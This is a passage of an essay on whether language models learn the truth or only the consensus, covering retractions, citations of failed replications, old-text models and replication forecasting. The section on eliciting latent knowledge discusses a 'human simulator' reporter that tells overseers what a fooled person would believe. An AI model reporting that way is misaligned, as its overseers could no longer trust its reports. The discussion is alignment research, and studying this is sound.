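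Recognising that a paper was withdrawn is also different from rejecting its claim. A model might correctly state that vaccines don't cause autism but fail to recognise the abstract of the retracted study. The opposite failure, in which a model repeats the claim, is probably more harmful to users. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating scientific claims without accounting for later revisions or retractions. Chat products that search the web can avoid some of these mistakes by looking up a paper's status.

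### What later authors write

Authors who cite a retracted paper could add the correction that the paper itself lacks, but they rarely do. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. In *Retracted publications and their citation in dental literature*, 10.4% of 530 citations mentioned it, and the rest treated the data as reliable.

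Retraction makes authors cite a paper less. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers before the retraction, but less than half as many two years after it. *Self-correction in science* also reports that citations fell by more than half. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that a newer study found no such effect for one author's papers. But The Scientist reports that editors took an average of five years to publish notices about those papers, by which time citations were near their natural peak. That would make any effect of the notices hard to separate from the usual decline.

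For a model, this decline is a poor substitute for a rebuttal. When authors quietly stop citing a paper, its claim becomes rarer in new text, but nobody has written that the claim is wrong, and the older citations remain in the training data.

Wikipedia editors can correct old text, but they are slow to do it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the site's editing history. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years before editors added a warning or removed them. A page copied after a removal, like a journal article corrected in place, contains no statement that anything was wrong for a model to learn from.

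Failed replications, in which researchers repeat a study and don't get its result, have even less effect on later text. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at studies that three large projects had tried to repeat in psychology, economics and general science. Only 12% of later citations of the studies that didn't replicate acknowledged the failure. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* reports that fewer than 3% of articles citing 98 psychology papers also cited the attempt to replicate them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also covers successful replications and an author can acknowledge a failure without citing that particular attempt.

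Most authors can go on citing a study favourably even after very strong evidence contradicts it. A well-known 1998 experiment on ego depletion, the idea that exercising self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task, had 67 participants. A replication published in 2016 had 2,141 and found essentially no effect. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, estimated that 79% of citations of the original were favourable before the replication and 77% afterwards. In 2019, only 18% of the articles citing the original also cited the replication. Other cases went somewhat better. Among articles citing a study that claimed facial expressions affect people's emotions, the share that also cited its replication rose from 13% to 41% in three years.

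Across the four findings that Hardwicke and colleagues studied, about half of the articles that cited both the original study and the replication but still favoured the original explicitly defended it, most often by arguing that the replication had used different methods. There is some sign of gradual correction. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used 228 papers to estimate that a failed replication reduced citations by 14% on average, and found that the reduction grew over time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* found a drop of 5–9% in its smaller sample, which could have been chance.

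A model trained to predict 2019 articles about ego depletion would have done best by predicting a favourable citation and no mention of the failed replication. The replication had been published, but it was a small part of what people wrote about the subject.

### Why a retraction is a noisy sign of falsehood

How often a model would be wrong to treat "retracted" as "false" depends on why journals retract papers. Gracia searched peS2o for retracted papers and counted the reasons Retraction Watch recorded for the ones he matched. A retraction notice can give several reasons, so a paper can be counted under more than one.

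| Reason | Share of papers | What it implies about the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% | They lack support and may be wrong |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% | Nobody checked them properly, and the data may be invented |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% | Some of the evidence is unreliable |
| Plagiarism | 11% | Nothing, as other people reported them first |
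| Duplicate publication | 10% | Nothing, as they also appeared elsewhere |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% | The evidence is worthless |

A paper mill is a business that sells papers to researchers who want publications. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 62,735 retracted papers, of which 11,716 had paper mills listed as a reason for retraction. A mill that invents data has an incentive to invent unsurprising results, because those attract less scrutiny, so some of its claims may well be true. Such a retraction is a reason to disregard the paper as evidence, but not to believe the opposite of what it claimed.

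*Post retraction citations in context* describes a paper that was retracted although nobody had shown that its method didn't work. The 2011 paper presented a way to separate the parts of a brain scan, and the journal retracted it in 2014 because it closely resembled a conference paper that other researchers had published two years earlier. Researchers cited the retracted paper 37 times and the earlier one 38 times, and none cited both.

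Shi and colleagues allowed for this problem by separating retractions for fraud or error from those for reasons such as disputed authorship. Only about half of the citations in their analysis of correction times involved retractions for fraud or error.

The absence of a retraction is even weaker evidence that a paper is right. The three replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used replicated only 39% of the psychology experiments, 61% of the economics studies, and 62% of those from *Nature* and *Science*. Some of the failures may be the replicators' fault, but far more published findings are doubtful than the 0.041% of papers that journals retracted in Mohasel Arjomandi's sample. He points out that journals should have retracted some of the remaining papers too.

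### A famous retraction and a typical one

Krestnikov's small models followed whichever version of a rule was more common in their training text, so it matters how often a false claim appears with its correction and how often without it. We can estimate this ratio for one of the best-known retracted papers, a 1998 article in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that claimed a link between the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine and autism. Most of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole article in 2010.

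Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read 1,153 scholarly works that cited the Wakefield article. They found that 493 mentioned its partial or full retraction. Of the 660 that did not, 272 appeared before any retraction.

Hsiao and Schneider's figures imply that the average retracted paper in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, had about 21.8 citations, of which only 6.2 came after the year of retraction. If 5.4% of those later citations mentioned the retraction, the average paper had about 0.3 citations mentioning it.

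| | Wakefield paper | Average retracted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that mention the retraction | 493 | About 0.3 |
| Citations that do not | 660 | About 21.5 |
| Uncorrected for each corrected | 1.3 | About 64 |

The second column is rough, because the 5.4% is based on passages in open-access articles and the other figures are based on whole articles. Including the retracted paper itself and its retraction notice would lower the ratio from 64 to about 17. A few heavily cited papers also raise the average. Half of all retracted papers had at most two citations after the year of retraction, so for most of them the notice is probably the only corrective text in the scholarly literature.

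Counting only mentions of the retraction also understates how much text corrects the vaccine claim. Suelzer and colleagues judged that 838 of the 1,153 works disputed or criticised the article, and only 94 supported it. Critics had pointed out the article's small sample and the lack of supporting evidence from population studies well before the journal retracted it. By this measure, there were almost three corrected mentions for each uncorrected one. The count covers only scholarly works, and journalists and health agencies have also rebutted the claim many times.

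So a model can learn that the vaccine claim is false by memorising a verdict that appears thousands of times in its training text. Fame doesn't guarantee this for every retracted paper, as Thelwall's results show, but it does make authors who cite the paper more likely to mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study of two notorious Covid-19 papers, which found that 47.5% of citations mentioned the retraction.

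When an error is obscure, what a model learns depends much more on other text. One of the errata Gracia found copied on the web concerns DHCP, the system that assigns addresses to devices on a network. The published standard gives the code for one option as 51 instead of 53. Few people will read that erratum, but software has to use 53 to work, so manuals and program code contain the right number many times. A model can learn it from them without any corrective text.

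The French directive with the wrong record-keeping period has some support of this kind, though less. Gracia used only corrigenda that changed a single language version of a law, so the other versions were presumably right from the start. A model trained on several languages could have detected that the French text differed from the rest. The models in his test chose between the original and corrected passages at close to chance, so they seem to have made little use of that evidence.

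## Disputes settled after training, and claims no one has settled

In most of the tests so far, the verdict appeared in print before the model's cutoff, so the model could have answered correctly from memory. When a dispute is settled only after the cutoff, the model cannot have memorised the outcome, but it may still have absorbed the evidence, the arguments on both sides and the majority view among specialists. A model that tracks verdicts will give the majority's answer even when that answer turns out to be wrong. If a model picks the eventual winning side more reliably than the specialists did, it must be using something else in the text.

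### How to test a model on old disputes

If a model were trained on text up to the end of 1930, its training data would not include the outcomes of two disputes. Most English-speaking geologists then rejected Alfred Wegener's argument that Africa and South America were once joined, but geologists came to accept it in the 1960s. Most astronomers also doubted that the lines some observers saw on Mars were canals, and photographs from the Mariner 4 spacecraft in 1965 showed no canals.

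The researcher should choose the disputes by a rule fixed before seeing the model's answers, such as including every question that a 1929 reference work describes as open and that a later measurement answered. Someone choosing from memory would pick too many famous reversals like Wegener's, which would inflate the score of any model that tends to disagree with specialists. The table shows how four predictors would do on 100 imaginary disputes if the specialists were right in 80 of them.

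| Predictor | Right when specialists were right (80) | Right when specialists were wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the specialists | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Always disagrees with them | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Has some information of its own | 74 | 10 | 84 |

On the reversals alone, the coin does as well as the informed model. Overall, the informed model beats the specialists by four disputes, because it got ten right that they got wrong and six wrong that they got right. That lead could easily be luck. The same proportions over 1,000 disputes would be hard to put down to luck, so the test needs a long list of disputes.

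The model should read each side in its supporters' own words. It should be asked about "the displacement of continents", because "plate tectonics" came later and would give the answer away. Each pair of positions should appear in both orders, because several of the models Gracia tested answered "B" almost regardless of the content.

The next step is to compare the model with expert opinion at the time, which is more informative with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. Suppose 80% of geologists rejected Wegener's claim and the model gives it a 40% chance. If we treat the geologists' split as a 20% forecast, the model gave the claim twice the probability they did. Wegener was right, so the model's log loss is 1 bit lower than theirs. Had he been wrong, it would have been 0.42 bits higher. Averaged over many disputes, this difference shows whether the model's probabilities contain information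 that expert opinion lacked.

The outcomes should come from observations that neither camp controlled. If the only evidence of an outcome is a shift in opinion, a model could pass by predicting that shift from signs that younger geologists were becoming more receptive to Wegener's theory. Finally, the researcher has to search the training text for anything written after the cutoff, because even one preface from 1970 could reveal who won.

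No published study appears to have run this test, either on models trained on old text or on recent models using newly settled disputes. But researchers have built models that could be used for it, and have tested other models on replications and experiments.

### Models that stop at 1913 and 1930

A modern model told to forget everything after 1930 would be no substitute. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, the model might still side with Wegener without mentioning plate tectonics.

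Two teams have instead trained models from scratch on historical English text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913.

Luo and colleagues tested both models on 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Strict scoring required the right year and correct information that was not in the question, while lenient scoring required only the extra information. The last row of the table gives scores on hard multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing gets about 25%.

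| | Talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Events before the cutoff, strict | 34.5% | 6.2% |
| Events before the cutoff, lenient | 53.3% | 20.3% |
| Events after the cutoff, strict | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Events after the cutoff, lenient | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| School science (before chat training) | 35.6% | 27.9% |

The low scores after the cutoff don't establish that the training text was free of later material. TypewriterLM strictly recalled only about one in sixteen events from its own period, so it would presumably fail to recall most leaked events too. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*. Their filter used each work's main date, which for a serial can be the year it began. This serial began in 1882, so volumes published decades later could pass the filter. An earlier version of TypewriterLM also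 described the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Later information has leaked into Talkie too. Levine and colleagues found that it can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern image-reading models sometimes insert modern facts into their transcriptions of old pages, so better transcription is not an easy remedy. The standard base version of GPT-1900, another old-text model, also includes some data from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

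Both teams also checked how well their models predicted descriptions of events from different years. In the measurements by Luo and colleagues, Talkie's average loss rose from 1.138 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.605 after it, and TypewriterLM's from 1.235 to 1.604. We would expect this rise from a cutoff, but it does not prove that the training data contained no later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese model trained on text up to 1840, found that loss also rose for later years in old-text models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test work itself. Loss reflects how much text about a year a model was trained on, so it can rise even if the training data included a little text about later years.

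Talkie's predictions resemble an educated opinion from 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when the model was asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was that the nations had had enough of war. The answer added that trouble might start between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia. Yet the model's parameters contained leaked details of the Second World War. So a wrong answer about the future does not show that the training text was free of material from after 1930, and in a test on disputes a leak might help with some questions and not with others.

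Existing benchmarks for these models mostly measure how well they represent the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions about what a writer of a given date and background would have said. Talkie chose the period's answer to 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions, compared with 34.1% for a twin trained on modern web text. A benchmark like this could help establish what people thought at the time. But wherever the period was wrong, a model that reproduced its opinions perfectly would be tracking the verdict rather than the truth.

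Other researchers have tested whether models trained on old text can make discoveries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it clues to later physics. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, and imitated the phrasing of old books.

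Judging a dispute should be easier than finding an answer from scratch, because other people have already stated both answers, but the model's cutoff date still matters. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes preferring theories that fit well-tested principles, and applies this rule to Einstein's general relativity. The theory would have looked very unlikely in 1900, when physics assumed absolute time and flat space. By 1915 physicists had revised those principles, and the same rule would have favoured it. A model with a cutoff in 1900 could therefore weigh the evidence well and still reject the truth.

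A stronger model would also help. TypewriterLM does barely better than guessing on hard school science questions, so if its answers agreed with the geologists of its day, we could not tell whether it relied on their authority or was unable to follow the argument.

### Predicting replications and experiments

Recent models are far more capable, and researchers can ask them to forecast whether an experiment will replicate. The result depends more on the world than on anyone's opinion of the experiment, and organisers can withhold it until the forecasts are in.

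*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* comes close to testing whether a system that learns experts' verdicts also learns the truth. It describes three AI systems built to predict how experts would rate a claim's chance of replicating. The systems modestly matched the spread of expert ratings but could not tell claims that replicated from those that did not, which the experts could do to some extent. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports success rates of 76% and 78% for two methods of collecting human forecasts, while none of three automated methods, probably the same three systems, was consistently effective. A system can therefore learn the usual pattern of expert judgments without learning what makes them accurate. But these systems imitated the experts only modestly well, and a better imitator might have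 picked up some of their accuracy.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes reproducible research, began a public contest in which teams trained their systems on replication results and then scored new claims. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median entry had a 53% chance of rating a claim that replicated above one that failed in the first round, barely better than chance, and a 66% chance in the second. Even in the second round, most of the scores for the two kinds of claim overlapped, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. Results were weaker in the third round, which had only 41 claims, all from research on health behaviour. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams may have relied too much on the replication rate in earlier rounds, which was about 10 percentage points higher than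 in the third.

Two studies reported higher scores, but on results that were already published. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reached 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, some of which the models may have memorized. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the original effects appeared. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. However, nine of the 14 studies had replicated, and if the score measures how well the model identified those nine, always answering "replicates" would score 78%.

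Cues might explain the models' limited success. The replication debates have made it widely known that surprising effects from small samples often fail to replicate, and a model could score 66% by knowing little more than that. But small studies do produce more false findings, so a small sample is evidence as well as a contradiction cue, though evidence of a very general kind. To test whether a model knows anything about the particular claim, researchers could use pairs of studies with the same field, sample size and statistical strength, where only one study in each pair replicated. A model that relied only on those features would pick the right one half the time.

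Contradiction cues are a poor explanation for the results in *Variable names provide priors* (2026). Five language models received 100 examples from each of six datasets and had to predict further numbers. Three of the datasets came from experiments published after the models' cutoffs. The language models accounted for 76–90% of the variation in the data, and the best conventional statistical methods for 83–85%. Nobody had upheld or refuted the numbers being predicted, so a sense of which claims attract criticism would not have helped. The examples supplied much of the information, but the models also inferred from the variable names what sort of relationship to expect.

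Without such examples, models have done much worse at predicting experimental results. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Their accuracy was about 20% regardless of their confidence. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. Newer models may do better, but the lack of calibration is a particular problem for a supervisor who cannot check the answers, because the models' confidence would not help her tell which ones are right.

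### When the experts were wrong about multiplication

A conjecture in mathematics has just been overturned, too late for the result to be in recent models' training text. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a much faster method and conjectured that the best possible one would need about n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that figure in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson describes in his post "The Mathocalypse". Harvey confirmed in a note on the algorithm that month that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible.

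Suppose we had asked a model with a cutoff in September 2026 whether anyone could beat n log n. A model that always gave the true answer would have said yes. One that followed the consensus would have said no, perhaps with great confidence, and one that weighed the evidence should have said "probably not".

There was evidence for the consensus. Decades of work had produced nothing faster, and in 2019 Peyman Afshani and colleagues had derived the n log n limit for circuits from a conjecture about communication networks. But nobody had proved that conjecture or the limit itself, and mathematicians had been wrong about multiplication before. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could improve on the school method's n², and in 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one. Reports of that settled dispute could have helped a language model because, although they contain nothing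 about the new algorithm, they give a reason to be less confident in limits that nobody has proved.

A cautious model that gave a faster algorithm a 20% chance would have a loss of 2.3 bits on the actual outcome, compared with 6.6 bits for a confident model that gave it 1%. Had the limit held, the confident model's loss would have been only 0.3 bits lower. The confident model would have the lower average loss only if fewer than about one in 15 conjectures of this kind failed. A model can learn that failure rate from corrective text that records the failures, if other text records the conjectures that survived.

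Unlike the question about stomach bacteria, this one could be answered without any new observation. The algorithm followed from mathematics people already had, so a model could have found the truth by thinking hard enough, and an AI system did. Nozick's sensitivity condition is also difficult to apply, because a mathematical fact could not have been otherwise. We have to ask instead whether a model's way of judging conjectures gives the right answer for many of them. One example cannot show this, since a model that distrusted every conjectured limit would also have been right about multiplication.

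### Truth as the end of inquiry

Many questions will not be settled in time to score anyone's answer, but the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth in a way that would still apply to them. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he proposed that the true opinion is the one that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end.

If he was right, the truth is the last in a series of verdicts. On stomach bacteria, Palmer's verdict in 1954 was an early one and the expert panel's in 1994 was a later one. Corrective text would then be valuable because it records how opinion changes as evidence arrives. A model that had learned this pattern from thousands of disputes could try to predict what specialists will eventually conclude about a question that is still open.

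The main objection concerns facts that have left no trace. The number of people in Lyon at noon on 1 March 1700 was either odd or even, but no investigation will ever establish which. Peirce considered such facts and replied that we have no right to assume inquiry would fail if people pursued it far enough. But if the traces are gone, we can say what an ideal investigator would have found only by appealing to the actual number. The verdict therefore depends on the fact, and the definition reverses that order.

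Whichever theory of truth is right, the log loss depends on the verdicts people had published by the training cutoff, not on those they would reach at the end of inquiry.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict this well, the system has to represent what is happening in the room, including things the camera misses. The owners train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

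They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's activity that represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

Now a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor's activity represents an empty pedestal behind a photograph. The direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training never penalised the human simulator, because owners who were fooled would have labelled the case wrongly too. Harder examples and more careful labelling improve the judge that the reporter has to simulate, but some tricks will still fool that judge. Christiano, Cotra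 and Xu considered many ways of favouring the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, and for each one described a case in which it might fail.

Corrective text helps the human simulator because a model pretrained on many human verdicts already has much of the machinery for simulating a judge, and the reporter could use it.

The same text also contains cases in which later judges discovered that the first ones were wrong. Suppose the owners train a reporter on the evidence available in 1954 and label the answers with what doctors knew by 1994. These labels would penalise a reporter that simulates a gastroenterologist of 1954, because it would get the stomach bacteria wrong, but not one that simulates a doctor of 1994. Old corrections can therefore rule out the simulation of poorly informed judges, but not of well-informed ones. Modern text also includes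 the 1994 verdict, so a model trained on it would not need to reason from the older evidence.

Even a direct translator would report only what the model believes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post by a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme, imagines a chatbot in 1543 that has learned astronomy mostly from church text. Asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun, it honestly answers no. The post contrasts this with a chatbot that sets the church's authority aside and examines the observations. But in 1543 the older system predicted the planets' positions about as well as Copernicus's did, so a good reasoner would have been unsure, and a direct translator would have reported that doubt.

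### Finding a model's knowledge without labels

If a reporter trained on human labels learns to repeat human mistakes, one solution is to train it without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues did this with Contrast-Consistent Search, described earlier, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

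Burns set out the wider argument in an essay that December. It can be put in four steps:

1. A very capable model will represent whether claims are true, because this helps it predict text.
2. Truth has a structure that few other properties share. For example, a claim and its negation cannot both be true.
3. A search for that structure will therefore find only a few candidates, such as the model's own view and its picture of what people believe.
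4. A small amount of further information is enough to tell which candidate is the model's own view.

The argument is appealing because people's mistakes can affect only the last step, after the search, when the researcher chooses among a handful of candidates. Making that choice correctly is much easier than labelling every hard question correctly.

Corrective text supports the first step and part of the third. A history of medicine covers both what people thought and what turned out to be true, so training on such text can encourage a model to represent the two separately. If the model represented only the consensus, a search could find nothing else. But corrective text also weakens the third step. Each side of a long dispute has its own consistent set of verdicts, and a model that can predict both sides may represent both. This somewhat supports the objection in *My reservations about discovering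 latent knowledge* that there could be hundreds of candidates.

The more candidates there are, the more information Burns's last step needs. Choosing among 256 takes at least 8 bits, which means eight yes-or-no questions if each rules out exactly half of the remaining candidates, and more if the candidates sometimes err. The useful questions are those on which people were wrong and now know it, and whose correction the model has not read. Disputes settled after the training cutoff meet both conditions, so the test that nobody has yet run would also supply the questions this step needs.

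Newer label-free methods look for agreement among a model's answers to many questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* measures how well a model can predict each answer from all the others. The method did better than people on one task, which is good evidence that avoiding human labels can avoid human errors. But this doesn't show that the method would work where people's errors are consistent with one another, because a model can also predict those wrong answers well from each other.

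*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends the measure to answers written in free text. Models whose answers predicted each other better also tended to rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Because the ranking comes from human votes, the correlation doesn't show whether consistency goes with truth or with what voters like. Pretrained models judged the consistency of answers better than chat models did, and they improved with size, while larger chat models did worse. The post attributes this to pretraining aiming at truth and chat training aiming at people's preferences, but style may just affect chat models' judgments more.

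Forecasts of real events are a better check, because the outcome does not depend on what the voters think. When the researcher trained models to forecast accurately, their answers also became more consistent, but training them for consistency did not make their forecasts more accurate. These results are preliminary, but they fit the earlier objection that a mistaken consensus can be as consistent as the truth.
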